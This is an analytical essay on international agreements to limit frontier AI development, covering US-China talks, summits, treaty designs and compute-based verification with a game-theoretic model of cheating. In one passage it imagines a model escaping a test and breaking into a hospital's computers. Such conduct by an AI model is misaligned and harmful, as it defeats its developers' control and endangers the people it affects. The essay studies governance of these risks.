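| Biological weapons | 1: few programmes, many laboratories | 2: none as weapons | 1: rarely used | 2: other weapons | 0: easy to hide | 2: decades |
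| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | 2: few laboratories, shared funders | 1: still to come | 0: none | 2: safer experiments | 1: published work | 1: years |
| Germline editing | 0: many laboratories and clinics | 1: small but growing | 1: a few children, effects unknown | 2: embryo screening | 0: hard before birth | 2: decades |
| Fossil fuels | 0: billions of users | 0: enormous | 1: growing slowly | 1: cheap for some uses | 2: fuel records, satellites | 1: decades, many already lost |
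| Frontier AI | 1: few leaders, more followers | 0: enormous | 1: small incidents | 1: partial | 1: large sites only | 0: perhaps months |

These scores are judgments, and anyone who makes them already knows how the older cases turned out. Adding them up would be misleading, because one very bad condition can ruin an agreement even when all the others are good. Biological weapons total 8, close to the 9 for nuclear weapons, yet the Soviet Union broke the biological treaty on a massive scale because nobody could check. AI scores zero on two conditions, and either might be enough to ruin an agreement.

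**Key actors.** A handful of companies in two countries build the strongest models, so a limit could start with an agreement among a few parties. Dasdan, whose count also includes universities, open-source communities and everyone who deploys a model, rates AI much worse on this point. The narrower count is right for an agreement on the largest training runs, but only until less advanced developers can reproduce dangerous capabilities cheaply. The wider count is right from then on.

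**Commercial value** is the least disputed entry. CFCs were a billion-dollar-a-year product when DuPont gave them up, while Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in three months. Governments and companies act on the value they expect, even if much of it is imaginary, as investors who expect the boom to collapse would argue. Unlike the ban on CFCs, a limit on new models would at least let companies keep selling the old ones.

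**Visible harm.** People have seen AI models break into computer systems and produce abusive images, but they have not seen a catastrophe. The leaders who called for control in September think these incidents are warning enough. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, would treat them as ordinary faults that people can find and fix. The ozone hole prompted governments to act before scientists had agreed on its cause, so a striking enough AI incident might do the same.

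Dasdan sees no close substitute for AI, in business or in war. That seems too strong if only the most advanced models were limited, because existing models and specialised systems, such as those that predict protein shapes, can already do much of what customers want. But they would not satisfy a government that feared a rival's stronger model.

**Ease of detection.** Frontier training needs large data centres, which draw a lot of power and are hard to hide. But an outsider can't tell from the building what a model is learning. Optimists think regulators can monitor training by counting chips. Pessimists reply that developers need fewer chips as methods improve, so a chip limit that catches every dangerous training run today may miss some in a few years.

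**Time available.** Experts disagree most about this entry. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper, and a full ban on chemical weapons came 78 years after the first large gas attack. In the scenario behind Gan's race models, the dangerous period for AI lasts 18 months. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades, which would raise the score from 0 to 2. A 2023 survey of AI researchers that Dasdan cites falls in between. The researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047, though such forecasts don't show how much warning anyone would get.

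Countries could also have less time to respond to cheating the longer an agreement lasts. The response window is the time a country has to act after a rival secretly breaks the agreement and before the breach becomes decisive. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates that this window shrinks during a pause because both countries keep adding compute that a cheat could use. In an illustrative example, a country six months behind a paused leader would need a year to catch up if it cheated at the start, but less than six months if it cheated two years later. By comparison, the producers of illegal CFC-11 had about five years before anyone exposed them.

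## What governments have agreed internationally

Governments have signed many declarations and one treaty about frontier AI since 2023, but none of them limits how powerful a model anyone may train. The treaty is about human rights and mostly exempts research. The United States and China, home to nearly all the leading developers, have agreed to warn each other about serious incidents and to keep talking.

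### Summits, institutes and the United Nations

| Arrangement | Members | Duties | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit series, since 2023 | 28 countries and the EU at first, nearly 90 countries and organisations by 2026 | Voluntary promises | A shared scientific report, company safety plans |
| Network of safety institutes, since 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Voluntary exchange of methods | Joint tests of a few models |
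| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | The EU and more than a dozen countries have signed | Binding on those that ratify | None visible on frontier developers |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | 40 experts; all UN members | A yearly summary of the science and a yearly meeting | Too new to judge |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | 29 founding countries | Cooperation on AI development and rules | Too new to judge |

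More countries joined the summits as they moved away from their original subject. The Bletchley declaration was about catastrophic harm. In Seoul, six months later, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to define what level of risk would be intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The Paris summit in 2025 focused more on investment and public benefit. About 60 countries signed its statement, including China, but Britain and the United States refused, and Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". In New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and China both endorsed a voluntary declaration, largely about sharing AI's benefits. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

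Two results have lasted: the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a report commissioned at the Bletchley meeting, and the safety plans that about a dozen companies published after Seoul. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause, and no government penalised it because the commitments had never become law.

The network of safety institutes does more technical work. Its members have tested the same models side by side and found that small differences in method can change the results a lot, which is useful to know before writing a treaty that depends on such tests. In late 2025 the members removed the word "safety" from the network's name. The network has no power over developers, and China is not a member.

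The Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify it must keep public bodies' use of AI consistent with human rights and democracy. They must also address the risks from private companies, but may choose how. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on unreleased systems, so it hardly affects the training of more powerful models. The United States signed it under Joe Biden but has not ratified it, and so has few duties under it.

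The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel may summarise evidence but not prescribe policy, and it cannot cover military AI. Even so, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

China has started its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries founded it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. The founders include Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan (Fortune, 2026). Xi Jinping also promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and a Chinese weather-warning tool for 30 countries.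 These offers spread AI more widely and place no limits on it.

None of these bodies has a budget close to the $200 million a year that the IAEA spends on nuclear verification. When the network of institutes began, governments and foundations promised about $11 million for research on AI-generated content, which is not one of the most serious dangers. More money would not change much yet, because there are no rules for inspectors to check compliance with.

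### Washington in September, Shenzhen in November

The United States and China first discussed AI risks officially in Geneva in May 2024, but those talks stalled (MacCarthy and Schonander, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents agreed that their governments would try again, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

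The Washington summit in September gave the talks a name and added the incident channel. The Americans had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security at talks just before the summit, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The two governments have described the results of both autumn summits differently:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
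|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Military decisions | Humans must be involved | Not in the report of the Shenzhen meeting |
| AI under human control | "Human judgment firmly in command" | AI must "always" remain under human control |

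The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese State Council then published nearly the same sentences with "AI" instead, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. This difference in name matters less than the Chinese foreign minister's briefing, reported in Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). In it, Wang Yi does not mention the incident channel. He talks about preventing misuse and says the two countries should use their strengths "rather than guard against each other", which is probably a complaint about American chip controls.

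Nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident. It is also unclear what the U.S. and China would have to tell each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By mid-November, there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

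If a Chinese company's model escaped from a test and broke into an American hospital's computers, a quick call could keep Washington from treating this as an attack by the Chinese state. But Chinese officials would first have to find out about the escape, and then admit that a Chinese company had lost control of a model. American officials could easily be uninformed about incidents at American companies too, since no federal statute requires developers to report them. The channel therefore depends on how well incidents are reported within each country.

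Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out American hopes for the dialogue on 10 November. The two sides would exchange methods for testing models before release and try to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nothing in the plan would slow development. The American and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting nine days later do not describe any result from the exchange due that month.

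AsiaOne reports that Bessent called the understanding on military AI one of the trip's major achievements, but described it in two ways. In one version, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no major operation should start without human involvement. Under this narrower version, a commander could launch an attack and leave drones to choose their own targets. "Involved" is also vague. It could mean approving every strike or signing one order for the day.

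The Chinese report of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for human control of AI, but it doesn't mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Biden and Xi had already agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that agreement. Until Beijing confirms the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, I would treat it as the American account of what was discussed.

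These agreements are limited but have some value. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the September summit was useful because it set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend keeping the talks modest by exchanging technical practices on cyberattacks, weapons misuse and unreliable systems, and by leaving out export controls. That would make the talks easier to sustain, but any limit on AI development would depend on export controls.

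### Why neither side wants to slow down

Beijing called September's pacing proposals fearmongering and suspects they are meant to contain China. The suspicion is understandable, because a freeze at today's levels would leave American companies ahead, and the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. An American who proposes a joint slowdown in the same week has to explain why it isn't another attempt at containment.

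The US government's main fear is losing its lead in AI. Bessent argues that the lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. This argument is somewhat convincing for cyber defence, where the side with the better model may find a weakness first. It is much less convincing for loss of control, because being ahead does not protect a country from its own model.

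The administration also objects to international rules as such. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump said much the same in Shenzhen. A treaty that preserved the lead would therefore answer only one of the two American objections.

Either position might change. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose full title also advises against counting them out, notes that worries about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the September agenda. That is a real change from Paris. Leicht and Singer write for the Carnegie Endowment that a slowdown has to include every major developer, and that requirement also gives Beijing something to bargain with.

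Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, slowing down is less risky for the United States than its officials say, and convincing China that a race is under way is riskier. But China's intentions could change before governments could write a treaty, and outsiders know little about what its leaders privately think.

The obvious trade would be for the United States to loosen its chip controls in return for a Chinese promise to limit training. But more chips would give China more capacity to break that promise, which is what Washington fears. The chips on offer also may not be worth much to Beijing. Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, because Chinese firms are building their own. If that continues, the United States will have less to offer each year.

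A frightening incident could make the United States and China more willing to cooperate, as the Cuban missile crisis did for the nuclear powers. Politics could also make them less willing. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington to test the current goodwill. A reasonable test of whether Trump and Xi are serious is whether they use their Miami meeting to define what counts as an incident and name the officials who will answer the hotline, since neither step gives up any advantage.

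### Designs for going further

People who think the existing arrangements are inadequate have proposed much more ambitious ones. All of these proposals require political will that doesn't exist today, though they don't all require the same kind.

| Design | Political will it needs | What it needs from other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | An agreement in 2029 that lasts through a pause and a restart | By 2035, nobody runs a frontier project outside the agreement |
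| Treaty against superintelligence | Both powers give up a technology they expect to be enormously valuable | Everyone joins, or goes without advanced chips |
| Agency like the IAEA | Governments accept inspectors and a rule for them to enforce | Most join, if only to keep their access to trade |
| Deterrence | No agreement, but readiness to sabotage a rival | Little, and weak countries get little say |

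In Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, governments reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. This schedule is attractive because it does not ask anyone to stop immediately. Governments would have six years to build trust and inspection systems before the pause, which is the hardest step, and five more for safety research before development resumed. How long a pause can hold depends on how well governments can verify compliance.

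An agreement that began in 2029 would have to survive the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036 before the restart, and Trump has shown how quickly a new president can revoke a predecessor's AI policy. The agreement might also start too late, because the 18-month dangerous period in Gan's models would end before 2029 if it began before the middle of 2027. Plan A therefore makes most sense to someone who expects fairly slow progress, or who expects national rules to hold companies back until then.

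**A treaty against superintelligence** would restrict AI development at an earlier stage. The most detailed text I know of is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has warned about AI for two decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and put smaller ones, down to 10^22, under supervision. The 10^24 ceiling is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and a hundredth of California's. Any group of more than 16 top-end chips, about two ordinary AI servers' worth, would have to move to a monitored site. The agreement would also restrict research that would make powerful AI possible with less compute.

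The treaty's ceiling on training compute is low so that better methods do not quickly make it useless. But companies have already trained many models with more than 10^24 operations, so the treaty would end frontier development as an industry. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead, and members would deny chips to countries that stay out and, as a last resort, use force against a dangerous project. I find it hard to imagine either government signing this without first seeing a disaster. But if superintelligence would probably kill everyone, as some people think, a gentler treaty would not solve the problem.

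**An agency modelled on the IAEA** is the most popular of these ideas with officials. OpenAI's leaders suggested one in 2023 for projects above some level of capability, and Guterres said he was open to it. The new institution in the September call by 22 leaders and ministers would have some of the same functions. However, the IAEA checks whether countries keep a promise they made in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they have made no such promise about AI. If governments founded the agency before making one, it would probably resemble the UN panel with a larger staff.

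*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international agency that would certify countries instead of companies. The agency would check whether each government regulates its own developers properly, and members would refuse to buy AI products from countries that failed or to sell them specialised chips. International aviation works in a somewhat similar way. This design avoids the awkwardness of an international body negotiating with private firms, and it gives smaller countries a reason to join. It is weakest for the hardest cases, the United States and China, because they are large enough to ignore a trade penalty and members might not dare to impose one.

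**Deterrence** does not require an agreement between governments. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of it called mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that saw a rival seeking permanent dominance through AI could begin by spying on the training run and quietly sabotaging it, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres.

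Deterrence is the easiest design to start because no parliament has to ratify a threat. But for it to work, each side has to detect a dangerous project in time, roughly agree on what makes it dangerous, and believe that sabotage will not lead to war. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt all of these conditions. AI capabilities are hard to measure, so two governments may reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead. Because cyberattacks can be secret, a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems.

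Another weakness of deterrence is that it discourages bids for dominance but does not prevent a company from losing control of its model by accident. The threat of sabotage could still be useful if it persuaded both powers that neither can win a race, since the nuclear superpowers began to accept limits at roughly the time they reached that conclusion.

### What the other countries could do

Most of these plans treat the rest of the world as something for the United States and China to manage, which underrates a few countries. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korean firms make much of the memory. An agreement that included these three governments could limit the chip supply of countries that refused to sign. So far the three have restricted exports mainly under American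 pressure and mainly against China. Using the same controls on American companies would be a very different decision, and Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence.

Countries without leading developers or chip factories have less power but still matter, because a company facing limits at home could move its data centres to them. Many of them want more AI, which Xi offered in Shanghai. Countries like these joined the nuclear and ozone treaties in return for benefits such as reactors or money. The natural equivalent for AI would be access to existing models, which would be fairly cheap to provide. None of the agreements that Trump and Xi have announced includes such an offer.

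## How limits on AI development could be verified

A country that pauses its own AI companies while a rival secretly continues could lose its lead without becoming any safer. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side has good reason to think the other is holding back too. Inspections can provide those reasons without goodwill. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases for years while their governments distrusted each other. Most proposals for AI would have inspectors count chips.

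*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals and divides verification into three tasks. Inspectors have to find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and make sure that chips in known data centres are not used for anything the agreement forbids. A country could cheat if inspectors failed at any one of these tasks.

### From counting chips to watching researchers

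No country checks another's AI development today, because no agreement limits it. In the table, "works now" means that the method exists and that using it would mostly require permission.

| Step | Works now | Prototype or plan | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips | Voluntary disclosures by companies | Audited reports on how companies use compute | Declarations to a rival or an international body |
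| Counting chips | Sales records, counts by visiting inspectors | None at scale | Tracking every new chip, chips that prove their location |
| Auditing data centres | Satellite images of large sites, physical inspection | Monitoring equipment on test racks | Permanent foreign inspectors |
| Confirming what large jobs are for | Companies' own logs | Rerunning declared work on one rack | Checks across whole data centres |
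| Evaluators inside companies | Voluntary outside assessments | Several organisations working inside Anthropic | Inspectors from the rival country |

Each government would start by declaring its data centres and the chips in them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises governments to prepare at home by requiring large compute providers to report where their AI data centres are. Governments could also pay universities and start-ups to keep their chips at large shared sites, so that inspectors would have fewer places to visit.

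Inspectors could start counting the chips at each site immediately if governments let them in, and they would install cameras to check that none were removed. They would need fewer visits if chips could prove their location, but they would still have to find the many existing chips that can't.

New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking every new AI chip from factory to data centre would work today. For existing chips, they use figures from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. It has matched only 15% of the chips to a specific site, though it looked only for large data centres and used public sources. Governments could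 also demand sales records and use their intelligence services.

Satellites can find a very large data centre, but a small one looks like an ordinary building. This is a serious problem for the treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which would put any group of more than 16 top-end chips under monitoring. Inspectors could find the smallest of these groups only through records or informants.

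At a declared site, inspectors can measure power use and network traffic. If those measurements don't show what the chips are doing, inspectors can have the chips switched off. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need purpose-built monitoring hardware but no speculative technology.

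Confirming what a large computing job is for is harder, because the same chips can train a model or serve customers. One approach is for a company to declare the code and data it used, and for inspectors to repeat a random sample of the steps on a machine they trust. If 1% of the steps differed from what the company declared, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. Inspectors would therefore need to repeat only a tiny part of a training run, provided the record of the run is complete.

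The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot of this method on one rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* also describes a test bed at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies have an interest in sounding optimistic. A large data centre contains thousands of racks, so neither project has yet shown that the method works at the scale a treaty would need.

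Even with a perfect record of a computing job, people could still disagree about its purpose. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition that deliberately errs towards counting work as capability research and ignores activities that use very little compute. The limit would restrict some harmless projects, but companies would gain less from relabelling dangerous ones.

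A definition like that would let auditors check how a company divides its compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly publish this division and that independent auditors confirm it. A government could then limit the share used for capability research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. In the supplements, they concede that the basic audit would not withstand the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would create, though they think extra checks could keep the errors small.

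The last step is to put evaluators inside the companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the result on trust. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even an evaluator with deep access can be unsure what the evidence means.

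In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it will host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how much of the research AI does by itself. The arrangement is voluntary and covers only Anthropic.

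AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes the most ambitious form of verification, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading companies and could read messages, code and records of computing jobs. Companies already keep most of these records, so nothing new would have to be invented. But each government would have to let a rival read the internal records of its most valuable companies, which is much more to ask than letting inspectors visit to count chips.

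### How long an agreement could last

Detecting a violation helps only if the other country still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by Gan, calculates how much time there would be. In its scenario, two countries pause when the leader's AI can automate coding and the follower is six months behind. If the follower cheats, it advances through its own research and by picking up what the leader already knows. This copying closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

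When the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, so the follower takes longer than six months to draw level. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, the time would be

catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u,

where *u* is the speed of copying divided by the speed of the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. With *u* = 3.9, a six-month lead gives 12 months. Gan's full model lets research speed up and gets the same 12 months.

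But the 12-month catch-up time shrinks during the pause, because companies keep installing chips that a cheat could use. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's race models, the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year of pausing and 5.7 months after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

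Faster detection costs more, so Gan asks when both countries would still pay for it. Each country's payoffs are:

- **2.5** if both pause.
- **3.2** if it secretly advances and its rival doesn't respond in time.
- **1.0** if both race.
- **0.6** if it waits while its rival advances.

Monitoring exposes a cheat at an average rate of *m* times a month. In a response window of *w* months, the chance of exposure is 1 − e^(−mw). An exposed cheat ends up in a race and gets 1.0, while an unexposed one gets 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay if

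2.5 ≥ (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 + e^(−mw) × 3.2,

which simplifies to *mw* ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5), or about 0.383.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. Cooperation therefore needs a window of at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

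| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| Restarting takes two months after an alarm | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never works |
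| The leader would get 55% of the control in a race, instead of half | 10.8 |

Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. In Gan's illustration, it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 6.8% while both countries cooperate. Cheating becomes less tempting, both countries will pay more for monitoring, and a window of 5.44 months is enough. Halving the cost of monitoring shortens the necessary window further, to 3.45 months. In that case the example stops at month 31.8, because Gan's planned pause lasts only 36 months and a follower that cheated later could not catch up before the pause ended.

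If monitoring cost half what Gan's main example assumes, cooperation in a longer pause would end at about month 37, according to Gan's equations. Plan A's pause would last 60 months. For cooperation to last almost that long, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what the example assumes. The comparison is rough because Plan A would pause at a later stage, when AI matches top human experts.

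It also assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, which would multiply it by about 1,000 in five years, although a pause would probably cut investment in chips. Limiting chip production as part of the agreement would make the response window shrink much more slowly, and may be the most useful change negotiators could make to a long pause.

The dates depend on several assumed inputs:

- The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgment.
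- Control over the future is worth four times as much to each country as everything else about surviving.
- The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.
- The leader's own cheating would take 12 months to become decisive, however much its compute grows.
- Countries can restart immediately after an alarm, and alarms are never false.
- The cost of monitoring is an illustrative number with no measurement behind it.

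The lag in Gan's model is plausible. In written testimony for a House committee in April 2026, Chan put China's best models several months or more behind American ones. The assumption about the follower's compute is harder to check. In the model, the follower's own research goes only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. Feith (2026), in Senate testimony, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. That range is similar to Gan's figure, but Chinese companies also use imported chips and rent chips abroad. If China can do more research of its own than Gan assumes, the window is shorter.

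Other assumptions affect the result even more. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with those from the underlying race scenario (2.3% for a three-year pause and 80% for a race), cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so deadly that a country would rather wait than restart, so its threat to respond would not be believable.

Monitoring can also "work" here without catching most cheating. At the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of succeeding. To catch 90% of attempts in time, a government would need six times as much monitoring, which neither country would accept in the main example, even on the first day. However, catching up with a paused rival may not be decisive. In Gan's simulation, a leader that ignored the cheating for all 36 months would still be first to build AI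 that outperforms the best human experts. The simulation's dates could be wrong by years, but its finding that a fixed gap gives less protection as compute grows is reliable.

A fixed gap is also a political problem. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will not sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. The last row of Gan's table shows a related problem, in which a follower that expects less from a race also gains less from the pause and is more tempted to cheat.

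### If better methods need fewer chips

The strongest technical objection to counting chips is that developers keep learning to do more with each one. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Those models fall below the threshold in California's law.

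Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, training a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take only 1.3 × 10^22 in five years. In about two and a half years, the 10^24 ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty would permit a model as strong as today's 10^26 ones. Smaller training runs also need fewer chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that the ability to find hidden sites would be the first part of the verification system to fail.

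One reply is that a five-year projection assumes research continues at full speed, but research also needs compute, which Kaplan still calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If an agreement cut the share of compute used for capability research from 64%, the figure in Larsen and Dean's example, to 15%, and the number of researchers stayed the same, software would progress about half as fast under Tadepalli's formula. Efficiency would then improve about 2.5-fold a year instead of sixfold, so the limit would last longer but would still need regular tightening.

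Some improvements also work only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and fourfold in a much larger one. A cap on run size would keep developers from getting the full benefit of such methods. But Davidson expects them to make little difference to whether AI could speed up its own progress without more chips. Epoch AI estimates software progress by separating it statistically from growth in training compute, and nobody has measured software progress after that growth has stopped.

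Governments could also lower the threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended setting it at 10^25 operations, IT之家 reports. McCandlish thinks this would affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because Anthropic trains more efficiently. A lower threshold helps for a year or two, but then regulators have to lower it again and inspect more companies.

Limits on capability would avoid this problem if anyone could measure capability reliably. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that each company commit to limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a newly trained model predicts text. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit, including that it does not reflect the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Finished models can be tested directly,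 but METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

Open-weight models also weaken limits, because anyone can download them. Once such a model is public, no inspector can recall it, and people can keep improving it with much less compute than the original training took. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

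The short lag is less damaging to an agreement that includes China, because large companies in China and the United States train the strongest open-weight models, and a limit on new training would stop their next models too. Lifland and colleagues argue that even a purely American limit would slow Chinese developers somewhat, because they would have weaker American models to learn from. Neither kind of limit affects models already published, so an agreement has to begin before the most dangerous capabilities spread.

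A compute limit could therefore gain a few years, and more if it also covered research. But verifying limits on research would require inspectors to know what researchers are working on, which is what companies and armies most want to hide.

### What inspection gives away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this conflict explains why arms control is rare. As Gan summarises their argument, the transparency needed to assure a rival that a country is complying can threaten that country's security, because inspectors may also learn how to attack it. An agreement is possible only when some level of inspection is both informative enough and safe enough. The 1946 talks on the Baruch plan failed partly because there was no such level.

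Inspections of AI could reveal where a country's most important data centres are weak, what its armed forces use them for and how its best models work. Gan's monitoring cost covers only the resources used for monitoring, not this danger. If the danger doubled the effective cost, cooperation would be impossible from the first day in the main example.

AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal most of the companies' secrets, so inspectors would reveal little new. This argument is stronger for commercial secrets than for military ones, and inspectors who can legally read everything would learn more than a state that steals some files. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader adds 2.9 months to the time the follower takes to catch up. If inspectors took the leader's methods home, inspections would therefore leave less time to respond to cheating, even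 though they would detect it sooner.

Engineers hope to let inspectors confirm narrow claims without revealing anything else. Amodo, for example, wants equipment that can confirm that certain chips are used only to serve customers, without revealing the model or customers' data. Radiation detectors did something similar for missiles under the INF Treaty. Fujimoto and Benz warn that no comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will cause harm. The approach is therefore promising for checking chips and training runs, but much weaker for determining whether a model is dangerous.

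Military computing is the hardest case. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises governments not to put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, because inspectors would have trouble getting in. But no major power will open all its military computers to a rival, and exempting them would leave an obvious place to train a forbidden model. A compromise might let each country keep a small number of unmonitored chips, too few to train a frontier model. That limit would have to fall as better training methods reduced the number of chips needed, and armed forces would resist the cuts.

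Both countries would also have to trust the equipment. Chinese officials would suspect an American-made monitor of spying, and American officials would suspect a Chinese-made one of hiding violations. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem with nuclear tests, and in 1988 their scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) says the experiment helped advance arms control, but also warns that technical cooperation between rivals has risks.

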